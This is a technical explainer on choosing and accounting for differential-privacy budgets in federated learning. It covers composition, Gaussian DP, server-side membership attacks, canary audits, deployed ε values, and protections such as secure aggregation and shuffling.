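As with the 512 signs, the sum is a worst case. Suppose a client reports the same yes/no bit 100 times through randomised response at ε = 0.1. The total ε is 10, which puts the ceiling on an attacker's accuracy above 99.99%. But each report is true only 52.5% of the time, and an attacker who takes the majority recovers the bit about 69% of the time. At ε = 0.5 per report, the majority is right more than 99% of the time, which is close to the ceiling.

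The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra δ′:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta')} + T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 each, the advanced composition theorem gives a total ε of 5.9, compared with 10 from adding up the rounds. At ε = 0.5 per round it gives 56, which is worse than the simple sum of 50, and it improves on the sum only after about 190 rounds. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* recommends the theorem for long-running systems, which is good advice only when the budget per round is small or the run is long enough.

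### The Gaussian rule

For Gaussian noise, an exact rule exists. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure a guarantee by a single number μ. It is the largest distance that one record can put between the member and non-member curves, in units of the noise's standard deviation. If a record can shift the client's message by at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, then μ is 0.2. Over several rounds the squares of the separations add up, so for *T* equal rounds

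$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_T^2} = \mu\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{best success rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{T}}{2}\right)$$

The rule holds even if the server chooses each model in the light of the client's earlier replies. For μ = 0.2 per round it gives:

| Rounds | Total separation | Best success rate | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% | 0.2% |
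| 10 | 0.63 | 62% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 84% | 14% |
| 400 | 4 | 98% | 82% |

The square root comes from averaging. In one round, the member's curve is centred on 1 and the non-member's on 0, both with a standard deviation of 5, so they overlap by 92%. If the server averages 100 replies, the centres stay at 1 and 0 because the record contributes the same amount each time, but the noise partly cancels and the standard deviation falls to 5/√100 = 0.5. The curves are then two standard deviations apart and overlap by 32%.

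Converting the total μ back into a single ε loses information. A μ of 2 limits the average success rate to 84%, which would match a pure ε of 1.7. But at an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker can flag members 138 times as often as non-members, which would match a pure ε of 4.9, according to *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026). The usual conversion gives an ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious rule of thumb, which also gives an ε of 10.

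A reader who sees only "ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵" would calculate a ceiling on attack accuracy above 99.99% for a run in which no attacker can exceed 84%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose that researchers report μ instead. They also show how to convert a pure ε into a valid μ, so the Gaussian rule can be applied to other mechanisms. For 100 rounds at ε = 0.1, the conversion gives a μ of 1.25, which limits any attacker to 73% accuracy, close to the 69% of the majority vote.

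A published privacy budget can cover a single round rather than the whole training run. For the counselling chatbot of Xue and colleagues, the stated ε covers one of 100 rounds. At a stated ε of 1, their noise formula implies a μ of about 0.2 per round, so a client that took part in every round would end with an ε of about 10, even if every assumption behind the formula held.

### Can the server average the noise away?

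Nguyen and colleagues argue that clients can't defend themselves by adding noise to their gradients, because the server can send the malicious neuron repeatedly and average the replies. They take the noise's standard deviation to be

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and calculate how many rounds the server needs to cancel it. At ε of 8 or more, the answer is fewer than 100. With four chosen neurons it is fewer than 60 at ε = 7.5, and with eight neurons fewer than about 10. The calculations with several neurons use δ = 0.01, which is very lax.

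Whether the argument works depends on what ε covers. The formula sets the noise for one round. Yet Nguyen and colleagues justify testing ε of 7.5 and above with an earlier finding that a CIFAR-10 model needs a budget of at least 7.53 to reach 66% accuracy, and that budget covers a whole training run. The two readings give very different results at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over 100 rounds, if the target's gradient is as large as the client's cap allows:

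| | ε = 8 for each round | ε = 8 for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, relative to the target's largest contribution | 0.6 | 6 |
| Best success rate after 1 round | 80% | 53% |
| Best success rate after 10 rounds | 99.5% | 60% |
| Best success rate after 100 rounds | practically 100% | 80% |

If the budget is 8 per round, the server needs far fewer than 100 rounds, because it only has to decide between two possibilities, not recover the gradient precisely. If the budget is 8 for the whole run, averaging the replies gives the attacker no advantage beyond what the accounting covers. Composition allows for the best possible use of all the replies, and the client adds ten times as much noise in each round to stay within the budget. The calculation is therefore a good argument against per-round budgets, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves link to composition, but not against noisy gradients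 as such.

Using more neurons doesn't let the server learn more than a correctly computed total epsilon allows, either. The client caps the length of each record's whole gradient, so if the target record activates eight neurons equally, each neuron's share is smaller by a factor of √8 than if one neuron used the full cap. Averaging the eight noisy values reduces the noise by the same factor, which cancels the loss. Several neurons help the server only if a single neuron's gradient would be shorter than the cap.

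### What changes the count

The number of rounds in the formula is the number in which this client replied, not the total number of training rounds, so *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* tracks each client separately. Its bound holds for any models the server sends, including those sent in an active attack, provided that the server knows nothing about the client's data beyond the earlier noisy replies.

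Random batches can reduce the privacy loss much further. Suppose a client replies in 400 rounds, with a μ of 0.2 for every record in the batch. If the client used every record in each round, the best attacker would reach 98% accuracy. If it used a sixteenth of its records at a time in a fixed order, each record would appear in 25 known rounds, and the limit would be 69%. If it drew a random sixteenth each time and kept the choice secret, the limit would be about 55%, because the server would not know which replies used a given record.

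Sampling has a large effect on the guarantee in real configurations. Gomez and colleagues analyse a CIFAR-10 training run under central differential privacy, with 2,000 steps, about a third of the data in each step, and noise with a standard deviation of 9.4 times the clipping norm. Its μ is 1.57, which limits attackers to 78% accuracy. Without sampling, the Gaussian rule would give a μ of 4.8 and a limit of 99%.

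Accountants, the programs that add up privacy losses, differ in how much they lower the total to reflect random sampling. *PAC-DP* counts only the rounds that a client joined but does not lower the total for random batches, so its totals tend to overstate the privacy loss. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* does lower the total for random batches of a fixed size. Common accountants instead assume that each record enters a batch independently, which makes batch sizes vary and can raise a client's memory use from 7 to 21 gigabytes. The fixed-size bound requires more noise, which lowers accuracy by around 1%.

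Randomly selecting clients protects privacy less than randomly selecting records, because the server knows which clients replied. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) finds that a client's total privacy loss over *T* rounds grows in proportion to q√(pT), where *q* is the share of records in a batch and *p* is the chance that the client takes part in a round. The *p* is under the square root because it only reduces the number of rounds the client joins, while *q* is outside because the choice of records also stays hidden from the server.

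An outsider who sees only the combined model may not know which clients took part, so client selection can also help hide them. But Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022) found in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* that when clients hold large datasets, the output may reveal with high confidence who was selected. Even then, client selection gave better privacy guarantees than sampling records alone.

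Local training steps also add to the privacy loss. If a client takes ten noisy steps before each reply, simple accounting counts all ten, so 100 rounds become 1,000 releases and a μ of 0.2 per step grows to 6.3. If the client instead adds noise once, to the finished update, each round counts as one release. But a record may have influenced every local step, so the noise must be scaled to the cap on the whole update rather than to one record's share of a batch average.

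Finally, the same record may appear more than once. Dong and colleagues prove that the guarantee for a group of *k* records weakens from μ to kμ. Four copies of a photo in one client's batch all shift the same noisy message, so a μ of 0.2 becomes 0.8 in a single round. If the four copies are on four phones, each phone adds its own noise, and the total is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4. Per-client accounting covers neither case, because it bounds the effect of changing only one record of one client.

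### Auditing a whole run

Federated training can take days or weeks, so an auditor can't repeat it thousands of times to measure an attack's error rates. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) audit during the actual training run. They add 1,000 artificial clients, called canaries, each of which sends a random direction as its update whenever it takes part. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular to each other and to real updates. If the model points even slightly towards a canary's direction, that is evidence that the canary took part.

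One study trained a word-prediction model on Stack Overflow posts, with 341,000 real clients who each took part in one of 2,048 rounds. It used central noise, and the guarantee covered all of a client's data.

| Proven ε | Estimated ε, attacker sees every round's combined update | Estimated ε, attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

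An attacker gains a great deal from seeing every round when there is little noise. The estimates are not upper bounds because they depend on one attack and on fitted bell curves, which is also why the first estimate can exceed the proven value. Under local differential privacy, the server sees more than either attacker because it receives each client's update separately.

Andrew and colleagues then included each canary one, two, four or eight times. With more appearances, the canaries' scores moved further from those expected of non-participants, and the estimated ε rose sharply at every noise level. The final model contains the noise from all 2,048 rounds however often a canary appears, so eight appearances shift its score about eight times as far as one does relative to the same noise.

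*CANIFE* (2022) pauses training at regular intervals, designs a canary for the current model and runs 100 attack trials to estimate the privacy loss of one round. A privacy accountant then extends these estimates to the whole run. In a training run on a collection of tweets, where the proven ε was 50, the estimates were well below the theoretical values. Andrew and colleagues object that extending the estimates this way assumes the server samples clients independently in each round, which real systems can't do.

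LDP-Auditor and the similar method in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) can audit the client's own mechanism without any federated training. For an audit to cover many rounds, each run of the mechanism should produce the full sequence of messages that a client would send. Testing one message at a time would miss a client that restarts its random number generator every round and so repeats its noise, because each message on its own has the right amount of noise.

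## Which epsilon should a federated project choose?

The right ε depends on whom a project wants to keep out, what the budget covers and how much risk its clients accept. The decisions are easiest in this order:

1. Name the attacker. If the server itself may cheat, only noise that the client adds will help, and the attacks to worry about are the active ones. If the worry is outsiders who see the finished model, a central budget costs far less accuracy.
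2. Fix the unit. It should be at least the whole record with its label, and everything a client holds if the client's records resemble one another.
3. Fix the number of replies. The budget has to cover all of them, because the losses from fresh noise add up.
4. Set the highest tolerable risk and convert it to ε.
5. Measure accuracy at that ε, preferably on public data, since tuning on the clients' own records can reveal something about them.
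6. Run the strongest available attack against the complete client code.

If an attack exceeds the limit set in step 4, there is an error, but an attack that stays below the limit is not a reason to raise ε.

### From a tolerable risk to a budget

Solving the ceiling formula for ε gives the budget for each limit on the attacker's success rate. The third column gives the equivalent limit for Gaussian noise, expressed as the total separation μ over all rounds. The last two columns show how sure an attacker can become that a particular record is a member.

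| Highest success rate | ε | μ with Gaussian noise | Highest certainty if 1% of candidates are members | Highest certainty if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.56 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.65 | 50% | 92% |

The certainty columns apply to pure ε-LDP. Gaussian noise allows higher certainty in rare runs.

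The attacker's certainty depends on the prior, their belief before seeing anything from the client, because the client's output multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If 1% of the candidates are members, the prior odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 3, the output can raise them to about 20 to 99, a 17% probability of membership. An attacker who starts from even odds can reach 95% with the same ε.

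A project that wants to keep an attacker with prior *p* below a certainty *c* can solve for the budget directly:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-c)}$$

With a prior of 1%, ε = 2.4 limits an attacker's certainty to about 10%, but the project doesn't control the prior. Someone who knows that a patient lives near the clinic and has the right symptoms may start at 30%, and then ε = 2.4 allows a certainty of more than 80%. Unless there is good evidence that attackers know little, it is safer to assume even odds and use the first column.

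### What a small budget costs

Suppose each client holds one value between −1 and 1 and adds Laplace noise. The noise on one report has a standard deviation of 2.83/ε. The server wants the average over *n* clients, and the noise gives that average a standard error of

$$\frac{2.83}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}$$

A standard error of 0.1 requires 800 clients at ε = 1 and about 4,800 at ε = 0.41. If four hospitals each reported one value at ε = 1, the standard error of their average would be 1.4, which is larger than any value they could have reported.

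Large populations help because the clients' noise partly cancels in the average, while each report the server receives still contains all of that client's noise. With four times as many clients, a project can halve ε and keep the same accuracy. The four hospitals have another option if the guarantee covers single patients, because a hospital that averages 1,000 patients' values before adding noise needs only a thousandth as much noise.

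The number of values in a report matters even more. If each client splits ε = 1 evenly over 512 values, the noise on each value is 512 times as large, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 210 million clients. If each client picks one of the 512 values at random and uses the whole budget on it, about 410,000 clients are enough. Both methods satisfy the same privacy guarantee, but the single-value report is easier to attack. The best attacker can tell two opposite records apart 70% of the time, compared with 51% when the budget is split.

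The choice of mechanism cannot remove the cost altogether. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, cite a proof that in the worst case the number of clients needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{\min(\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon^2)}$$

where *d* is the number of values. Below ε = 1, halving the budget quadruples the number of clients. Above 1 it only doubles it. Bhowmick and colleagues, who worked at Apple and Stanford, designed mechanisms that match this rate for every ε up to *d*, whereas the best earlier ones matched it only below 1.

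Local noise reduces accuracy so much partly because a budget of ε limits each client to sending roughly ε bits of information about its data. At ε = 1, that is far too little to convey a gradient with hundreds of numbers. The noise also has to hide the largest contribution anyone could make, even when the problem is easy and most people's data would barely move the model.

Low-dimensional reports are therefore the easiest way to make a small ε workable. Even with the naive split, reporting the 50 features per image that Yue and colleagues use would take about 2 million clients to reach a standard error of 0.1 at a total ε of 1. That is roughly a hundredth of the number needed for 512 values.

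Full gradients are at the other extreme. Keeping to the 60% limit over 100 rounds with Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation of about 20 times one record's largest contribution. In a gradient that averages 64 records and has a maximum length of 1, that contribution is 1/64, so every parameter receives noise of about 0.3. Over a million parameters, the noise has a total length of about 300. About 95,000 clients would have to reply in every round for averaging to reduce it to 1, the greatest length the true gradient can have. Secret random batches would lower that number, but a project with a few dozen clients can't train a large model this way at a small ε.

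### The dispute over large budgets

Researchers disagree about what to do when no tolerable ε gives a useful model. On the stricter view, a large budget is hardly a guarantee. In his blog post *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Damien Desfontaines points out that at ε = 7, an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion about someone can end up more than 99% sure.

Bhowmick and colleagues accept this reading of the mathematics. They call the LDP guarantee "almost vacuous" when ε is much larger than 1, if the attacker only has to decide between two possible inputs. Their case for large budgets concerns a different attacker, a curious onlooker such as a company employee, who sees every client's message but knows little about anyone's data and wants to reconstruct it. For this attacker, they prove that

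$$\Pr[\text{good reconstruction, given the report}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{good reconstruction without it}]$$

An onlooker can guess a random four-digit code with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and seeing a report at ε = 5 raises that to at most 1.5%. For richer data, the protection can remain strong at much larger ε. For example, an onlooker might try to guess the direction of a list of 512 numbers that summarises an image, where a guess counts as good if its correlation with the truth is at least 0.5. If every direction is equally likely beforehand, the chance of a good guess stays below one in a million even at ε = 50.

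The result depends on the onlooker knowing little about the data beforehand. Text is easier to guess than a random direction, because some words are common. For such data, Bhowmick and colleagues recommend that people contribute only once they have enough varied items, and that ε stay at a small fraction of the number of items. *sqSGD* (2022), a method for compressing gradients and making them private, uses the same reasoning to set ε just low enough to prevent reconstruction.

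This argument does not establish any protection against membership inference. The server already has the target record and only has to decide whether it was used in training, so it can guess correctly half the time without any report. The bound on its success rate is that one half multiplied by e^ε, which reaches 1 at ε = 0.69, so from that point the bound no longer limits the server. Bhowmick and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider a small ε essentially the only effective protection against a powerful outsider who sees the final model, and they add central noise on top of the local noise to provide it. The central noise does not protect against the server.

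Desfontaines defends large budgets because, in practice, a finite ε is better than the usual alternative. Organisations that reject differential privacy at a large ε usually publish the data anyway with improvised anonymisation, which has no provable limit on leakage and which attackers have repeatedly broken. With differential privacy, if someone later finds an attack, the organisation can lower ε until the guarantee takes effect, without redesigning the system.

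Desfontaines recommends two calculations before a project accepts a large ε, and illustrates them with a fictional model of hospital stays. Better privacy accounting might reduce a person's ε from 42 to 21 without any change to the algorithm. A finer analysis might then show that ε is 7 for one hospital visit and 2 for one diagnosis. Of these values, only an ε of 2 noticeably limits a membership attacker, to a success rate of 88%. The project could therefore fairly claim to protect a single diagnosis, but not to hide that someone was a patient.

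The practical argument for a large ε is weaker for federated learning with a dishonest server. Large budgets have been reassuring mostly for published statistics and finished models, whereas a server that sees each reply and chooses the weights has much more information and control. The alternative to a large ε may also be one of the protocols described below rather than poor anonymisation.

### Official guidance and budgets in use

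The public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It noted that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, but that experiments have found some of the larger ones do not give meaningful privacy. It also described how to set ε as an open question. NIST published the final version in 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

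The draft emphasizes the unit of privacy even more. Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the guarantee covers single purchases, an attacker may still be able to tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. They also advise reporting a guarantee's original parameters, not just the converted ε.

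Desfontaines maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which gives the unit for each budget. The table shows several of its entries that use local noise. The last column gives an attacker's maximum success rate for one unit.

| Use | Local ε | Unit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | one user, six hours | 84% |
| Apple: types of health data in use | 2 | one user, one day | 88% |
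| Apple: popular emojis | 4 | one user, one day | 98% |
| Google: new words typed on Gboard | 10 | one word | above 99.99% |
| Apple: new words typed on iPhones and Macs | 16 | one user, one day | above 99.9999% |

These are all counts or simple statistics from very large populations, where local noise reduces accuracy least. Their budgets are still not small, and they renew, so the total epsilon can grow over time. Microsoft's could add up to about 200 over a month for someone whose habits don't change. Gboard users contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, which allows a total epsilon of 600.

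The closest match to federated training under an untrusted server is Google's work on text selection in Android, where the clients jointly add the noise. Desfontaines reports that its ε is "in the hundreds" and that its privacy unit is unpublished.

A project that copied one of these epsilon values for its own gradients would be using a budget set for something else. This may already be happening. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that the few published values are becoming de facto benchmarks for engineers. They propose that NIST host a public registry of deployments, building on a prototype with more than 30 entries.

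A registry entry has to record more than ε to be useful. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) notes that the guarantee also depends on the privacy unit and on whether noise is added locally or centrally. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies often omit such details and that ε values span a wider range in industry than in academic research.

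### Who sets ε

Clients usually take both ε and the mechanism from the server, as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2023. This defeats the purpose of local noise if the server is the attacker. A dishonest server could announce a large ε, or announce a small one and supply a mechanism that adds too little noise, as OME does at its usual setting. The client would see nothing unusual, and its model would be more accurate.

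Clients can protect themselves without tuning anything. They need a limit on their total ε that the server cannot change, and a record of how much they have already used. They should take the mechanism from a source that outsiders have audited, and their own code should enforce the limits that determine how much noise it adds. In the system of Yue and colleagues, for example, the server supplies the feature extractor, and the amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the features. If the client also took that figure from the server, the server could understate it and get reports with too little noise. The client can prevent this by clipping the features to a fixed range itself, whatever extractor it receives.

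Inspecting the client software is harder on a phone, where the company that runs the server often writes the app too. The local privacy guarantee then relies on the company shipping the code it describes. Published source code and independent checks that the installed app matches it would reduce that dependence. Hospitals or banks that train a model together can more easily have their own staff run and inspect the client software.

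### When the necessary ε ruins accuracy

If the noise needed to stop active attacks damages the model too much, as it did in the 2025 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a project can reduce what it sends, recruit more clients or change what the server sees. The options below need less noise than full local protection, but each relies on something local noise doesn't.

| Method | What the server sees | What has to hold |
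|---|---|---|
| Local noise | each client's noisy report | the client's own code adds the noise |
| Secure aggregation alone | the exact sum | many clients contribute to every entry of the sum |
| Distributed noise | a noisy sum | most clients are genuine and add their share |
| Shuffling | noisy reports without names | whoever mixes the reports doesn't help the server |
| Noise added by the server | the exact data, sum or updates | the server is honest |
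| Checking the model | ordinary updates | the check recognises the attack |

**Secure aggregation**, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, does not by itself stop an attack that uses a chosen neuron. If only the target record activates the neuron, clients without that record contribute zero, so the sum is non-zero exactly when some client holds it. The server learns that the record is in the project but not which client holds it. It could find out by sending the working neuron to one client and a permanently inactive copy to the rest. To prevent this, clients need a way to check that they all received the same model.

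Secure aggregation helps if the neuron sometimes responds to other records. Suppose it responds to one non-member in 1,000, and 100 clients each use a batch of 64. The chance that at least one of the 6,400 records sets it off is about 99.8%, so the server would get a false alarm almost every time. Local noise makes these accidental responses more common, which is why a modest local ε and secure aggregation work better together than either does alone.

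**Distributed noise** adds a formal guarantee to the sum. With 1,000 clients, each adds about 1/32 of the noise the sum needs, so the total noise is 32 times smaller than if every client added the full amount. This noise also works against the inactive-copy trick, because the other clients still add their shares. Desfontaines notes that the guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server. A server that filled the round with fake clients could subtract their contributions, leaving only the target's small share of noise. When the separation μ for the sum is 0.2, the best attacker is right 54% of the time. If 999 of the 1,000 clients are fake, μ rises to 6.3 and the success rate to 99.9%.

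**Shuffling** puts an intermediary between the clients and the server to remove names and mix the reports. Each report can then have a large local ε, because an attacker can't tell whose it is. For Gboard's search for new words, Desfontaines lists a local ε of 10 per word and a corresponding central ε of 0.32, which would limit an attacker to 58% accuracy. With shuffling, the central figure holds only if the intermediary keeps the names to itself. Otherwise, only the local noise protects the clients from the server. Model updates are also harder to anonymise than single words, since a server that sends each client a slightly different model may be able to recognise the replies.

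**Noise added by the server** gives the best accuracy and requires the most trust. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) reduces what the server sees by avoiding gradients. Each client passes its images through a public, fixed encoder, computes totals for each class of image and sends them once through secure aggregation. The server adds Gaussian noise, generates artificial images from the noisy totals and trains a model on them. Because clients send their totals only once, privacy loss does not accumulate over rounds. The accuracy is competitive with that of methods that add no noise.

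The guarantee covers the finished images and model, but the server still sees the exact totals before it adds the noise. If a class has only one record, its total is that record's encoding. Hoefler and colleagues also treat class labels as public, so their basic version leaves the number of records in each class exact. That would be a poor fit for a clinic whose classes are diagnoses.

Checking the model for signs of an attack does not reduce accuracy if it works. Weights that the server set directly are easy to spot because many are zero. If the server trained the neurons instead, a client could run the model on its own batch and withhold the gradient of any neuron that only one or two records activate. But a server that knows this rule can evade it, for example by making the neuron respond to a few common records as well as the target and then measuring the size of the gradient. Withholding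 a gradient can also reveal that the batch contained something unusual. Without noise, the check provides no ε and does not limit how well an unknown attack could work.

Clients can also cooperate without the server's help. Bai and colleagues let a group of clients, such as several devices of one person or hospitals under one administration, divide the classes among themselves so that each record is used less often. The members then add noise that cancels when the server sums their updates. Seven passive attacks did much worse against this method, and the model lost little accuracy. The method assumes that every member is honest and that the server doesn't tamper with the model. The server can still recover the exact total of the group's updates, so the noise can hide which member holds a record but not whether the group does.
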